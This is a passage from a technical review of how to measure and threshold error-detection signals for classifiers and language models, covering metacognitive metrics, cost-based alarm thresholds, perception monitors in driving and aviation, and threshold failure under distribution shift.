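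Differences in d' probably don't explain the whole difference in AUROC between tasks, because the models used the full confidence scale only in task A. When a model uses only a few ratings, many answers tie and the AUROC moves towards 0.5, while meta-d' allows for coarse ratings. With a fine-grained score, ideal observers with GPT-5's meta-d' in tasks B and A would have AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.88, a gap of 0.08, but the actual gap is 0.15. So roughly half of the gap seems to come from how GPT-5 used the scale. An alarm that relies on these ratings would have the same ties, so the effect matters in practice.

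### Where meta-d' does not apply

Meta-d' requires a task with two possible answers. When a language model answers an open-ended question, there are no two stimulus classes to tell apart, so there is no type 1 d' to divide meta-d' by. Cacioli explains that if a researcher uses right and wrong answers as the two classes instead, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness by confidence. The ratio then stays near 1 however well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The remaining variation reflects unequal variances. In Cacioli's data, the ratios calculated this way had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slopes.

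*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses a version of this calculation for six language models on multiple-choice questions and maths problems. Its d' measures how much more often confidence exceeds a threshold for right answers than for wrong ones, and its meta-d' applies the same formula at a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. The ratio of meta-d' to d' would be exactly 1 if the two thresholds were the same, but when they differ, even ideal confidence scores can produce a low ratio. In the example of the pedestrians and poles, type 2 d' was 1.12 at one threshold and 1.50 at another, which gives a ratio of 0.75.

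Dai and Wang's ratios range from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. They rank the six models in the same order as the AUROC, so they add little to it here. The study's main finding is less affected by differences in accuracy because it compares each model with itself. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 raised every model's ratio (from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, for example), while accuracy stayed about the same. Part of the rise could still come from a change in how many answers exceed the threshold.

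A single d' does not describe the type 1 decision of an image classifier with ten classes, because some classes may be harder to tell apart than others, as pedestrians and cyclists may be compared with pedestrians and poles. Servajean and Servajean note that relabelling each answer as correct or incorrect makes the calculation possible, but may break the assumptions behind it. They also mention an alternative by Rahnev that divides the observed AUROC by the one expected from a fitted signal detection model. This ratio also depends on how well the model describes the type 1 task.

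For a two-class network, the ratio is valid but may not be very informative. The softmax confidence depends on the same logit margin that determines the label, so it keeps all the information behind the label. If the Gaussian model holds, the ratio must be about 1, and a different value mainly shows that the Gaussian model doesn't fit. The ratio is more useful when the confidence comes from a separate step, such as a rating that a language model states in words.

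### Measuring information instead

Meta-I doesn't need a type 1 d'. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed it as the mutual information between correctness and confidence, or how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. In bits, it is

meta-I = h(a) − Σ P(k) h(a_k)

where a is the overall accuracy, P(k) is the share of answers at confidence level k, a_k is the accuracy at that level, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p.

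Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, so the uncertainty about whether a given prediction is right is 0.72 bits. Half of its predictions have high confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have low confidence and are right 65% of the time. The average uncertainty within the two halves is 0.61 bits, so meta-I, the difference, is 0.11 bits. Dividing this by 0.72 gives about 0.15, so knowing the confidence removes about 15% of the uncertainty.

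This calculation works for any number of classes and for open-ended answers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) lists as one advantage that the calculation makes no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. But the result increases with the number of informative confidence levels, so compared classifiers should use the same number of levels. Small samples also inflate the result. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidences among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the information that remains by chance.

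Dividing by h(a) adjusts for how common errors are, but a stronger classifier still has an advantage. For the ideal observers with a d' of 1, 2 and 3, confidence removes about 6%, 19% and 32% of the uncertainty, even though all three use the available information perfectly. Meta-I therefore measures how informative confidence is rather than how well it uses the available information. There still seems to be no good substitute for the ratio in measuring the latter when answers are open-ended.

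The normalized version ranked Cacioli's four language models in the same order as the AUROC on both sets of questions. It also varied by topic, and was lowest for all four models on science and technology questions. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, confidence removed 8% of the uncertainty on those questions and 28% on pop culture and entertainment. Two models tested on different mixtures of topics could therefore differ in meta-I only because of the topics.

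### What abstaining gains

A more practical comparison is how much accuracy improves when a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Cacioli let the models abstain on half of the TriviaQA questions. Here are the results for three of the four models, with the share of uncertainty that confidence removes (normalized meta-I) in the second column:

| Model | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the most confident half | Gain in points |
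|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.300 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.263 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.151 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

The models rank in the same order by gain as by meta-I, with or without Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because each gain compares a model with itself, but a less accurate model has more room to improve. With a perfect confidence score, Llama-3-8B-Base could have gained 47.8 points, because its correct answers would fill almost the whole accepted half. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have gained 41.6 points and Gemma 37.3. As a share of the possible gain, Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes first with 59%, followed by the base model with 55% and Gemma with 47%. The order of the gains therefore depends partly on accuracy.

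The best model depends on how many questions it has to answer. Gemma is the most accurate of the four models when they have to answer every question. When they can skip half, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the best, although it has neither the highest overall accuracy nor the most informative confidence.

### Should one score cover both the classifier and its alarm?

Researchers who evaluate image classifiers disagree about how to compare error detection when accuracy differs. Bernhardt et al. want to keep the classifier's accuracy out of the score, so they object to risk-coverage curves, which mix the quality of the classifier with the quality of its confidence. For example, an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its residual error may be lower at every coverage even if its confidence is no better at detecting errors. They therefore compare confidence scores by AUROC and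 by the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%.

Jaeger and colleagues want the measure of error detection to include the classifier's accuracy. A confidence score that makes the classifier less accurate can get a better AUROC, as in the list of ten, and they think it shouldn't get credit for catching errors that it caused. Reporting accuracy next to the AUROC would reveal the problem, but anyone ranking the methods would still have to decide how to weight the two numbers. They propose using AURC because it combines them.

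The AUGRC formula from Traub and colleagues shows that both objections are right. Suppose a single network is right 80% of the time, an ensemble is right 85% of the time, and both have an AUROC of 0.85. The ensemble has a better AUGRC (0.030 versus 0.044) even though it is no better at detecting its errors, which is the objection Bernhardt and colleagues raise. In the list of ten, the extra error raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84, but the AUGRC gets worse, from 0.14 to 0.165, as Jaeger and colleagues would want.

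A combined score also sets how much accuracy counts relative to error detection. For a classifier with an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves the AUGRC about as much as raising the AUROC by 0.02. Jaeger and colleagues call the weighting in AURC natural, but neither AURC nor AUGRC accounts for how serious a missed error is or how many predictions a particular system can reject in practice.

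Subtracting the score of a perfect ranking doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Traub and colleagues cite work showing that excess AURC, which is computed this way, still depends on accuracy. The same subtraction for AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, so two classifiers with the same AUROC can still get different values.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the classifier stays the same, because the AUROC and the AUGRC then rank confidence scores identically. Jaeger and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the architecture and training fixed where possible. To find out whether ensemble disagreement is a better error signal than softmax confidence, a researcher can take the ensemble's labels and test both scores on them. The AUROC is the right metric for this because it measures how well a score ranks the errors of a given classifier.

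A hospital choosing between a single network and an ensemble needs to know which complete system lets fewer errors through, so a combined score such as AUGRC should reward higher accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Base has the best AUROC of the four language models, at 0.847, but its low accuracy gives it the worst AUGRC, about 0.174. Gemma and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are almost tied for the best AUGRC, at 0.126 and 0.127. However, if the system can hand half of the questions to a person, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is wrong on 17% of the answers it gives and Gemma on 20%. AUGRC hides this difference because it averages over all thresholds.

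## Where should the alarm threshold be set in safety-critical perception?

The best alarm threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, how often the classifier is wrong, and how well the uncertainty score separates errors from correct predictions. Signal detection theory combines these factors in one formula. In safety-critical perception, the formula often puts the threshold so low that most alarms are false.

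### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a prediction's uncertainty score implies a probability p that the prediction is wrong. Accepting it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a missed error. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. (Caught errors and accepted correct predictions count as free for now.) Flagging is therefore cheaper when

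p / (1 − p) > C_FA / C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds of an error before anyone looks at the score, e/(1 − e), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of errors to correct predictions at that score. So the alarm should flag a prediction when its likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − e)/e] × [C_FA/C_miss]

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the same formula for alarms in general and note that β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Rare errors make β large, which puts the best point on the steep left part of the curve, where the alarm flags little. If misses are very costly, β is small and the best point is far to the right.

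Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β gives the threshold

t = d'/2 + (ln β)/d'

If a classifier has an error rate of 5% and a d' of 1.5, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then β is 19/50 = 0.38 and the threshold is 0.75 − 0.645 = 0.105, just above the mean score for correct predictions. Among 10,000 predictions, the alarm catches 459 of the 500 errors (92%) and flags about 4,350 of the 9,500 correct predictions (46%), so only about one alarm in ten marks an actual error.

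This threshold gives the lowest total loss, even though the alarm looks bad. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total is about 6,400 units, compared with 25,000 without the alarm and 9,500 if every prediction were flagged. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain and vomiting, so often respond when there is no danger. A response that does little harm compared with the harm it prevents should produce many false alarms. Better evidence reduces them without making the system less safe. With a d' of 2.5 and the same losses for each type of mistake, the alarm would catch 95% of errors and flag only 19% of correct predictions.

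The cost ratio has a large effect on the result. With the error rate at 5% and d' at 1.5, the formula gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% | 64% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 63% | 12% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.105 | 92% | 46% | 10% |
| 100 | −0.36 | 97% | 64% | 7% |
| 1,000 | −1.89 | over 99.9% | 97% | 5% |

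If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the alarm catches only 11% of errors, because correct predictions outnumber errors by 19 to 1 and only very high scores make an error more likely than a correct prediction. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the alarm flags nearly every prediction, so this classifier isn't good enough for the job.

A single threshold on the score is only optimal if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score. With unequal variances, the ratio eventually reverses direction, as described earlier. If the classifier's confidence is well calibrated, an engineer can skip modelling the distributions and flag every prediction whose probability of error exceeds C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss), which is 1/51 or about 2% in the example. This requires accurate calibration at confidences near 98%, where a small error can move many predictions across the threshold.

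### What a flag triggers

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Most research on monitors leaves out the response, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025). The usual responses are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard, but the survey notes that a handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Switching to a simpler controller is another option, but that controller also needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually only a neural network can provide.

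Milder responses to an alarm include consulting a backup sensor, processing part of the scene at higher resolution, or giving a more general label. A classifier that can't distinguish between "car" and "truck" could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the planner.

If checking a second sensor makes a false alarm one-tenth as harmful, a miss becomes 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, up from 50 times in the example. The best threshold then flags 92% of correct predictions, so the system might as well use the second sensor all the time. A designer can also use two thresholds, a low one that triggers the second-sensor check and a higher one that triggers braking.

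A handover that often fails to prevent an accident justifies fewer alarms, because Meyer and Kuchar's full formula weights a miss by how much worse it is to miss an error than to catch it. If a driver who takes over prevents only half of the accidents, the ratio falls from 50 to 25, and the best threshold catches 82% of errors instead of 92%.

The harm from a miss is also hard to judge from a single image. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their tracking software loses the vehicle only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and a crash follows after five more. Fourteen misses in a row can therefore kill someone, even though a single miss does almost no harm. Assigning a penalty to each missed frame is a reasonable simplification only if the penalty accounts for how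 errors cluster in time.

### When people stop responding

The β formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, however many there are. That may be reasonable for a computer that consults a second sensor, but people change their behaviour when false alarms are frequent. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual pattern in safety-related workplaces. Designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, most alarms are false, and operators trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry wolf phenomenon. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts an extreme case from April 2016, when three fishermen drowned off the coast of Scotland after their trawler flooded. The boat had a flood alarm, but the crew had switched it off because false alarms kept waking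 them.

The evidence on drivers is more mixed. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), which included false alarms, participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. Some of the earlier simulator studies that it reviews found that false alarms reduced compliance, and others found little effect. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) points out that warning drivers earlier can lead to more false alarms, because the threat has more time to disappear after the alert.

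Lower compliance can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the example, the threshold for a cost ratio of 50 catches 92% of errors, and the higher threshold for a ratio of 10 catches 63%. If drivers respond to every alarm at the higher threshold, they have to respond to at least 68% of alarms at the lower one to prevent as many accidents. That is far from certain when only one in ten of those alarms is correct.

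An ideal driver would learn more when this alarm stays silent than when it sounds. An alarm doubles the odds of an error, from 1 in 20 predictions to about 1 in 10, while silence cuts them by a factor of nearly seven, to about 1 in 127. But people tend to adjust too little. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people shift their criterion less than the base rate and payoffs warrant, which psychologists call "sluggish beta", and in which most people also give a warning cue too little weight.

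Meyer and Kuchar also calculate how well a person and an alarm can perform together. For a person with a d' of 1, an alarm with the same d' raises the combined d' to at most about 1.3. An alarm with a d' of 0.5 raises it to at most 1.08. With an alarm whose d' is 2, the pair reaches at most 2.06, barely better than the alarm alone. The pair can do worse than the person alone if the person trusts a weak alarm too much, and worse than the alarm alone if the person trusts a strong alarm too little. These figures assume that the person and the alarm have independent evidence, so a driver looking into the same fog as the camera probably gains less.

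### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Many engineers choose the threshold by a rule that doesn't require them to specify the costs of misses and false alarms. The table applies five such rules to the same alarm, assuming an error rate of 5%, a d' of 1.5, and exact knowledge of both distributions. The last column gives the cost ratio at which the β formula would choose the same threshold.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
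|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 1% | 99% | 80% | 202 |
| Conformal recall of 90% | 90% | 41% | 42 |
| Residual error of 1% | 88% | 37% | 36 |
| Youden's index | 77% | 23% | 19 |
| Best F1 | 41% | 4% | 4.4 |

**Fixed miss rate.** This rule sets the threshold so that a chosen share of errors gets through. It comes from Neyman and Pearson, who fixed one of the alarm's two error rates and minimized the other, and proved that a threshold on the likelihood ratio does this best. The rule can be used without knowing the classifier's error rate or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It does require a good estimate of the lower tail of the errors' scores. In an earlier example, a wrong model of that tail gave a hit rate of 96% instead of the expected 99%. The rule also doesn't adjust the threshold when errors become rarer. If the classifier's error rate fell to 0.5% and the distributions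 stayed the same, the alarm would still flag 80% of correct predictions, and the threshold would imply that a miss is as bad as about 2,100 false alarms, up from about 200.

Engineers sometimes combine a limit on the miss rate with another rule. *A cost-sensitive random forest framework for ARP spoofing detection* (2026), which covers attacks on networks of medical devices, tries 18 thresholds, discards those with a miss rate above 0.5% on validation data, and picks the remaining threshold with the highest F1.

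**Youden's index** is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and the rule picks the threshold that maximizes it. At that threshold, the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so β is 1. The index gives equal weight to the two rates. This is commonly described as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, as in *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026). But when errors are rare, the hit rate is calculated from far fewer predictions than the false alarm rate, so each miss counts for more. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the rule therefore implies a cost ratio of (1 − e)/e, where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms.

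Smits illustrates this with a medical test on 120 people. When a quarter of them are ill, the index counts one missed patient as equal to three healthy people wrongly diagnosed. When three quarters are ill, it counts one healthy person wrongly diagnosed as equal to three missed patients. The chosen cut-off stays the same in both cases, although someone who considered the two mistakes equally bad should change it. With an alarm for classifier errors, the index would give each missed error more weight if the classifier made fewer errors, and this change could go unnoticed.

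The alarm threshold can be set to maximize F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 equals twice the number of hits (flagged errors) divided by the sum of all flagged predictions and all errors. Flagging one more prediction with probability p of being wrong adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 as long as p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore an error probability of half the best F1. In the example, the best F1 is 0.37, so the alarm flags predictions that are more than 18.6% likely to be wrong, and it misses 59% of errors.

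Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 may suit a search engine, but it is a poor default for a safety alarm because it gives a miss less weight relative to a false alarm as the alarm improves. When the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is a 40% probability of error, and a miss counts as only 1.5 false alarms. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* adds that methods for estimating the F1-optimal threshold need extra data and suffer from the winner's curse, in which the threshold that looks best on a small sample often does so partly by luck.

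Conformal prediction can use labelled examples to guarantee a minimum recall for an alarm without assuming any shape for the distribution. An engineer collects n known errors, sorts their uncertainty scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A new error will then reach the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint distribution.

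*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for robots. The monitor checks whether the camera image resembles a reference image, such as a view of the goal, so it detects a situation rather than a classifier's error. Because frames from the same run resemble each other, the method uses only one score per run, from the frame that is hardest to recognize. It guarantees that the monitor will recognize every relevant frame in at least 90% of new runs.

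For a simulated car reaching its goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 compared with the threshold with the best F1, but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For coming too close to an obstacle, the condition that matters most for safety, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92. In a simulated task with a robot arm, recall for grasping an object fell from 0.999 to 0.883. The method sets the threshold to reach the recall the engineer requested, so it loosens a threshold that was stricter than necessary. It also gives no guarantee about false alarms.

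**Learn then Test** puts a limit on the residual error. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies it to software that detects cars with lidar, a laser scanner. The method starts with a threshold so strict that the system accepts almost nothing, then loosens it step by step. At each step it tests the hypothesis that the residual error is above the limit. It stops at the first threshold where the test fails to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, and keeps the threshold before it. The order must be fixed in advance, because choosing freely among a hundred thresholds would make it more likely that one passes by chance.

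The chosen threshold meets the limit with at least 95% probability if the recordings are independent draws from the conditions in which the car will drive. Patel and Jung measured the residual error in each frame and averaged it over frames. At a limit of 1%, when thresholds were used in the conditions for which they were selected, the alarm rejected a median of at least 67% of correctly detected cars.

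A system can even meet the limit by accepting almost nothing, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. If the classifier's error rate is already below the limit, the rule requires no alarm, even when an easy improvement is available. A safety engineer therefore learns little from the residual error without also knowing the share of correct predictions that the system keeps.

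### Can anyone know the costs?

The β formula requires a judgment of how many needless stops are as bad as one injured cyclist, and the obvious objection is that nobody can say. The number would depend on the speed, the traffic behind the vehicle and the people involved, and many engineers would be uncomfortable writing it down.

Smits replies that every threshold is optimal for some cost ratio, so choosing one implies a judgment about costs even if nobody states it. As the last column of the table above shows, an engineer who chooses the threshold with the best F1 acts as if missing an error were about as bad as four false alarms. Smits adds that it is enough to know which mistake is more important to avoid, even without an exact ratio. If that is unclear because a test is still in development, the test doesn't need a threshold yet and can be judged by the area under the ROC curve.

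The first part of the reply is convincing, but knowing only which mistake is worse isn't enough to set a perception alarm. Nearly everyone would agree that a miss is worse, but an alarm set on that basis could catch anywhere from 11% to nearly 100% of errors, so an engineer needs at least a rough range for how much worse a miss is.

Even a rough estimate of the cost ratio helps keep the total cost low. If the engineer sets the threshold for a ratio of 50, the total cost is 10% above the minimum when the true ratio is 100 and 17% above it when the true ratio is 20. If the engineer assumes equal costs when the true ratio is 50, the total is three and a half times the minimum. It is therefore more useful to agree on the order of magnitude and check whether the decision changes across the plausible range than to argue about the exact figure.

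The same calculation can help people who refuse to name a ratio. They can compare several operating points and say which they would accept. For example, one might catch 63% of errors and flag 12% of correct predictions, while another catches 92% and flags 46%. Their choice reveals the ratio, which others can then dispute.

### How perception monitors are judged in practice

Researchers mostly report standard classification measures for monitors. Ferreira and colleagues list several, including the AUROC, F1, and the hit rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The alarm in the example would have a hit rate of 44% at that false alarm rate, but its threshold would be much stricter than the one an engineer should use at a cost ratio of 50.

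Safety engineers have started to use three other measures, each a share of all inputs. Safety gain, eH, is the share that are errors and that the monitor rejects. Residual hazard, e(1 − H), is the share that are errors and that the monitor accepts. Availability cost, (1 − e)F, is the share that the system handled correctly but the monitor rejected. The expected cost per input is residual hazard × C_miss + availability cost × C_FA, so these measures fit the β formula well.

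Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use them for an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. They tested a small object detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, misplaced it or reported one that wasn't there. They combined three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits specified for landing. Another checks whether the image has unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. The third looks for unusual values inside the network and is the closest to an uncertainty score. The hit rates and false alarm rates below follow from their figures by division:

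| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The combination cuts the residual hazard by almost half, but much of that drop comes from rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the hazard to 0.120. Dario and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the monitors of position and image properties reject errors hardly more often than correct detections, so they are close to random as alarms for errors. Their other purpose is to keep the system within its specified conditions.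 Among accepted images, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the third monitor alone lowers it to 18.1% while rejecting 11% of images.

Under the β formula, if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, every combination that Dario and colleagues tested does worse than rejecting every image, which amounts to not using the detector. Missing a runway is surely more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Dario and colleagues say that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

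A low availability cost can mislead in the opposite direction. Salvi and colleagues trained a monitor to recognize road conditions in which a detector misses objects, and compared it with other classifiers on photographs from real driving. When they counted only hazardous misses, their monitor had an availability cost of 0.032, against 0.431 for a monitor that flags at random and 0.769 for a neural network. But their monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, so its safety gain was zero, and in this test it was slightly worse than having no monitor. They nevertheless conclude that it protects the car without reducing availability. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses by flagging more than three quarters of all images.

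Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little safety to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions. This is partly fair, since hazardous misses made up only about 0.5% of images. But with so few misses, the comparison depends on about a dozen images, too few to rank the monitors.

Their data show another problem with treating every error as the signal. The detector missed at least one object in 40% to 47% of the images, but hardly any of those misses were dangerous. A perfect error alarm would therefore go off in nearly half the images, usually because the detector had missed a car that didn't matter. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms, where there is no emergency, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they ignore the context. A driver would probably treat both the same way. A monitor trained to detect only hazardous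 errors avoids these unnecessary alarms, but it has far fewer examples to learn from.

### What the safety standards ask for

According to Patel and Jung, two road-vehicle standards set requirements for risk and evidence but leave the choice of threshold to the engineer. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence.

ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Engineers can use these criteria to derive performance targets for individual parts, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that doesn't exist. The standard also requires them to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are specific conditions that can set off hazardous behaviour. Rain could be one, so showing that a threshold works in clear weather isn't sufficient.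 If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to identify this and report it to the developers of the surrounding system.

Acceptance criteria are closer to a fixed limit than to a cost ratio, but someone still has to weigh the harms when setting them. Salvi and colleagues give an example of how to convert a detector's miss rate into a crash rate for the vehicle. They put the miss rate at 23%. They assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h and ten frames a second is 0.22% of frames, and they assume that every miss causes a crash. Multiplying the two percentages gives crashes in 0.051% of frames, or about 18 an hour. No regulator would accept that rate, but the assumption that every miss causes a crash is deliberately pessimistic, since their own tracker tolerates several missed frames. A realistic estimate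 would need the probability of a long run of misses, which the frame-by-frame rate doesn't provide.

Patel and Jung add that a limit on wrong detections is not enough by itself. When the alarm rejects a correct detection, that vehicle is missing from the planner's input, which can be more dangerous than a false object. On nuScenes, one of their two datasets, the detector found only 40% of the labelled cars before the alarm rejected any. They therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must be reported to the planner, derived from the same acceptance criteria and tested under the same conditions. If no threshold meets both targets, the detector itself has to improve.

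## What happens to the curve and the threshold under distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an engineer used to set a threshold and the data the system applies it to. This shift can stop the threshold from working while leaving the ROC curve unchanged, or even improving it. A good AUROC on the new data is therefore no evidence that the old threshold still works.

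### Five changes that can break a threshold

Patel and Jung list four changes that can push the residual error over its limit if the threshold stays fixed. The scores of correct and wrong predictions can overlap more, a larger share of predictions can be wrong, both sets of scores can shift along the scale, or the errors can cluster in certain frames. A change in the spread of the scores should be listed separately, because it may not show up in the AUROC.

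The table applies four of the five changes to the previous section's alarm, which has a d' of 1.5, equal variances, a threshold of 0.105 and an error rate of 5%. The threshold is the same in every row.

| Change | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Residual error | AUROC | d' | z-ROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 46% | 0.8% | 0.856 | 1.50 | 1 |
| More overlap (errors' scores fall by 0.5) | 81% | 46% | 1.8% | 0.760 | 1.00 | 1 |
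| Error rate rises to 20% | 92% | 46% | 3.6% | 0.856 | 1.50 | 1 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 81% | 27% | 1.3% | 0.856 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Errors' scores 1.5 times as spread out, mean 1.91 | 89% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.856 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

The AUROC reflects only the greater overlap. In the last row, the errors' mean rises just enough to offset their wider spread, so the AUROC stays at 0.856 and only the slope shows that the spread has changed. d' also drops, to 1.31, but an engineer who measured only d' would mistake this for greater overlap. If the scores of both errors and correct predictions had become 1.5 times as spread out around their original means, the slope would have stayed at 1 and the AUROC would have fallen to 0.760.

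When all the scores fall by 0.5, the three measures stay the same but the criterion c rises from −0.65 to −0.15. On the ROC curve, this looks the same as raising the alarm's threshold, although the threshold hasn't changed. So c is worth recomputing in new conditions, even though it usually describes a choice of threshold.

The table leaves out bunching because none of its columns would show it. Suppose a car's software accepts 100 detections in ten frames, and five of them are wrong. If every frame has ten accepted detections and no frame has more than one wrong one, the average residual error per frame is 5%. Now suppose five busy frames have 19 correct detections each, and the other five have one wrong detection each. The residual error over all 100 detections is still 5%, but the average per frame is 50%, because in half the frames the only detection the car acts on is wrong.

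### Four times the errors on the same curve

The rise in the error rate is the most harmful change in the table, and no measure taken from the ROC curve can detect it. Before the shift, the classifier got 500 of 10,000 predictions wrong. The alarm missed 40 of those errors, and the system accepted 5,170 predictions in total, so the residual error was 0.8%. After the shift, the classifier got 2,000 wrong, the alarm missed 160, and the system accepted only 4,480 predictions, so the residual error rose to 3.6%.

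People who use this alarm might well think it had improved, because one alarm in three now marks an actual error, up from about one in ten. The share of predictions it flags has risen only from 48% to 55%.

To bring the residual error back to 0.8%, the threshold would have to drop to about −1.17, at which the alarm flags 88% of correct predictions. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost formula gives a threshold of −0.93, which flags 82% of them. The curve hasn't changed, but the points on it that an engineer can safely use now have much higher false-alarm rates.

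In practice the scores usually change too, but in Patel and Jung's results for rain, surprisingly little changed except the error rate.

### Early work on calibration under shift

Machine-learning researchers first studied this problem mainly through calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways, at five intensities each. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted validation data gave good calibration under small distortions, but calibration error grew considerably with stronger ones. Ensembles performed best under strong distortions, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

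That made ensembles a natural choice for systems that have to work in changing conditions. But the lidar detector and the thyroid classifier described below are both ensembles, and their thresholds still failed under distribution shift.

### A lidar threshold in rain, at a distance and on another dataset

Patel and Jung's October 2026 study is the most direct test of what happens to an alarm threshold under distribution shift. They used PointPillars, a neural network that finds cars in lidar data. Each ensemble consists of four such networks trained from different random seeds, and it reports a car only if at least three of them find it. A detection is wrong if its box doesn't overlap enough with any car that the dataset's annotators marked.

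They tested two uncertainty scores. The position score rises as the networks' estimates of the car's position and size diverge. The existence score rises as the networks' average confidence in the car's presence falls, and a network that detects no car counts as having zero confidence.

Patel and Jung used KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. They selected each threshold with Learn then Test in one condition and then used it unchanged in another. They moved thresholds between near and far detections, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, in both directions. For each move, they computed a confidence interval for the residual error, averaged over frames. The threshold passed if the whole interval was within the limit and failed if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive. The target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.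 They added looser limits of 5% and 10% to see where results would start to be conclusive. They repeated everything on five random splits of the frames.

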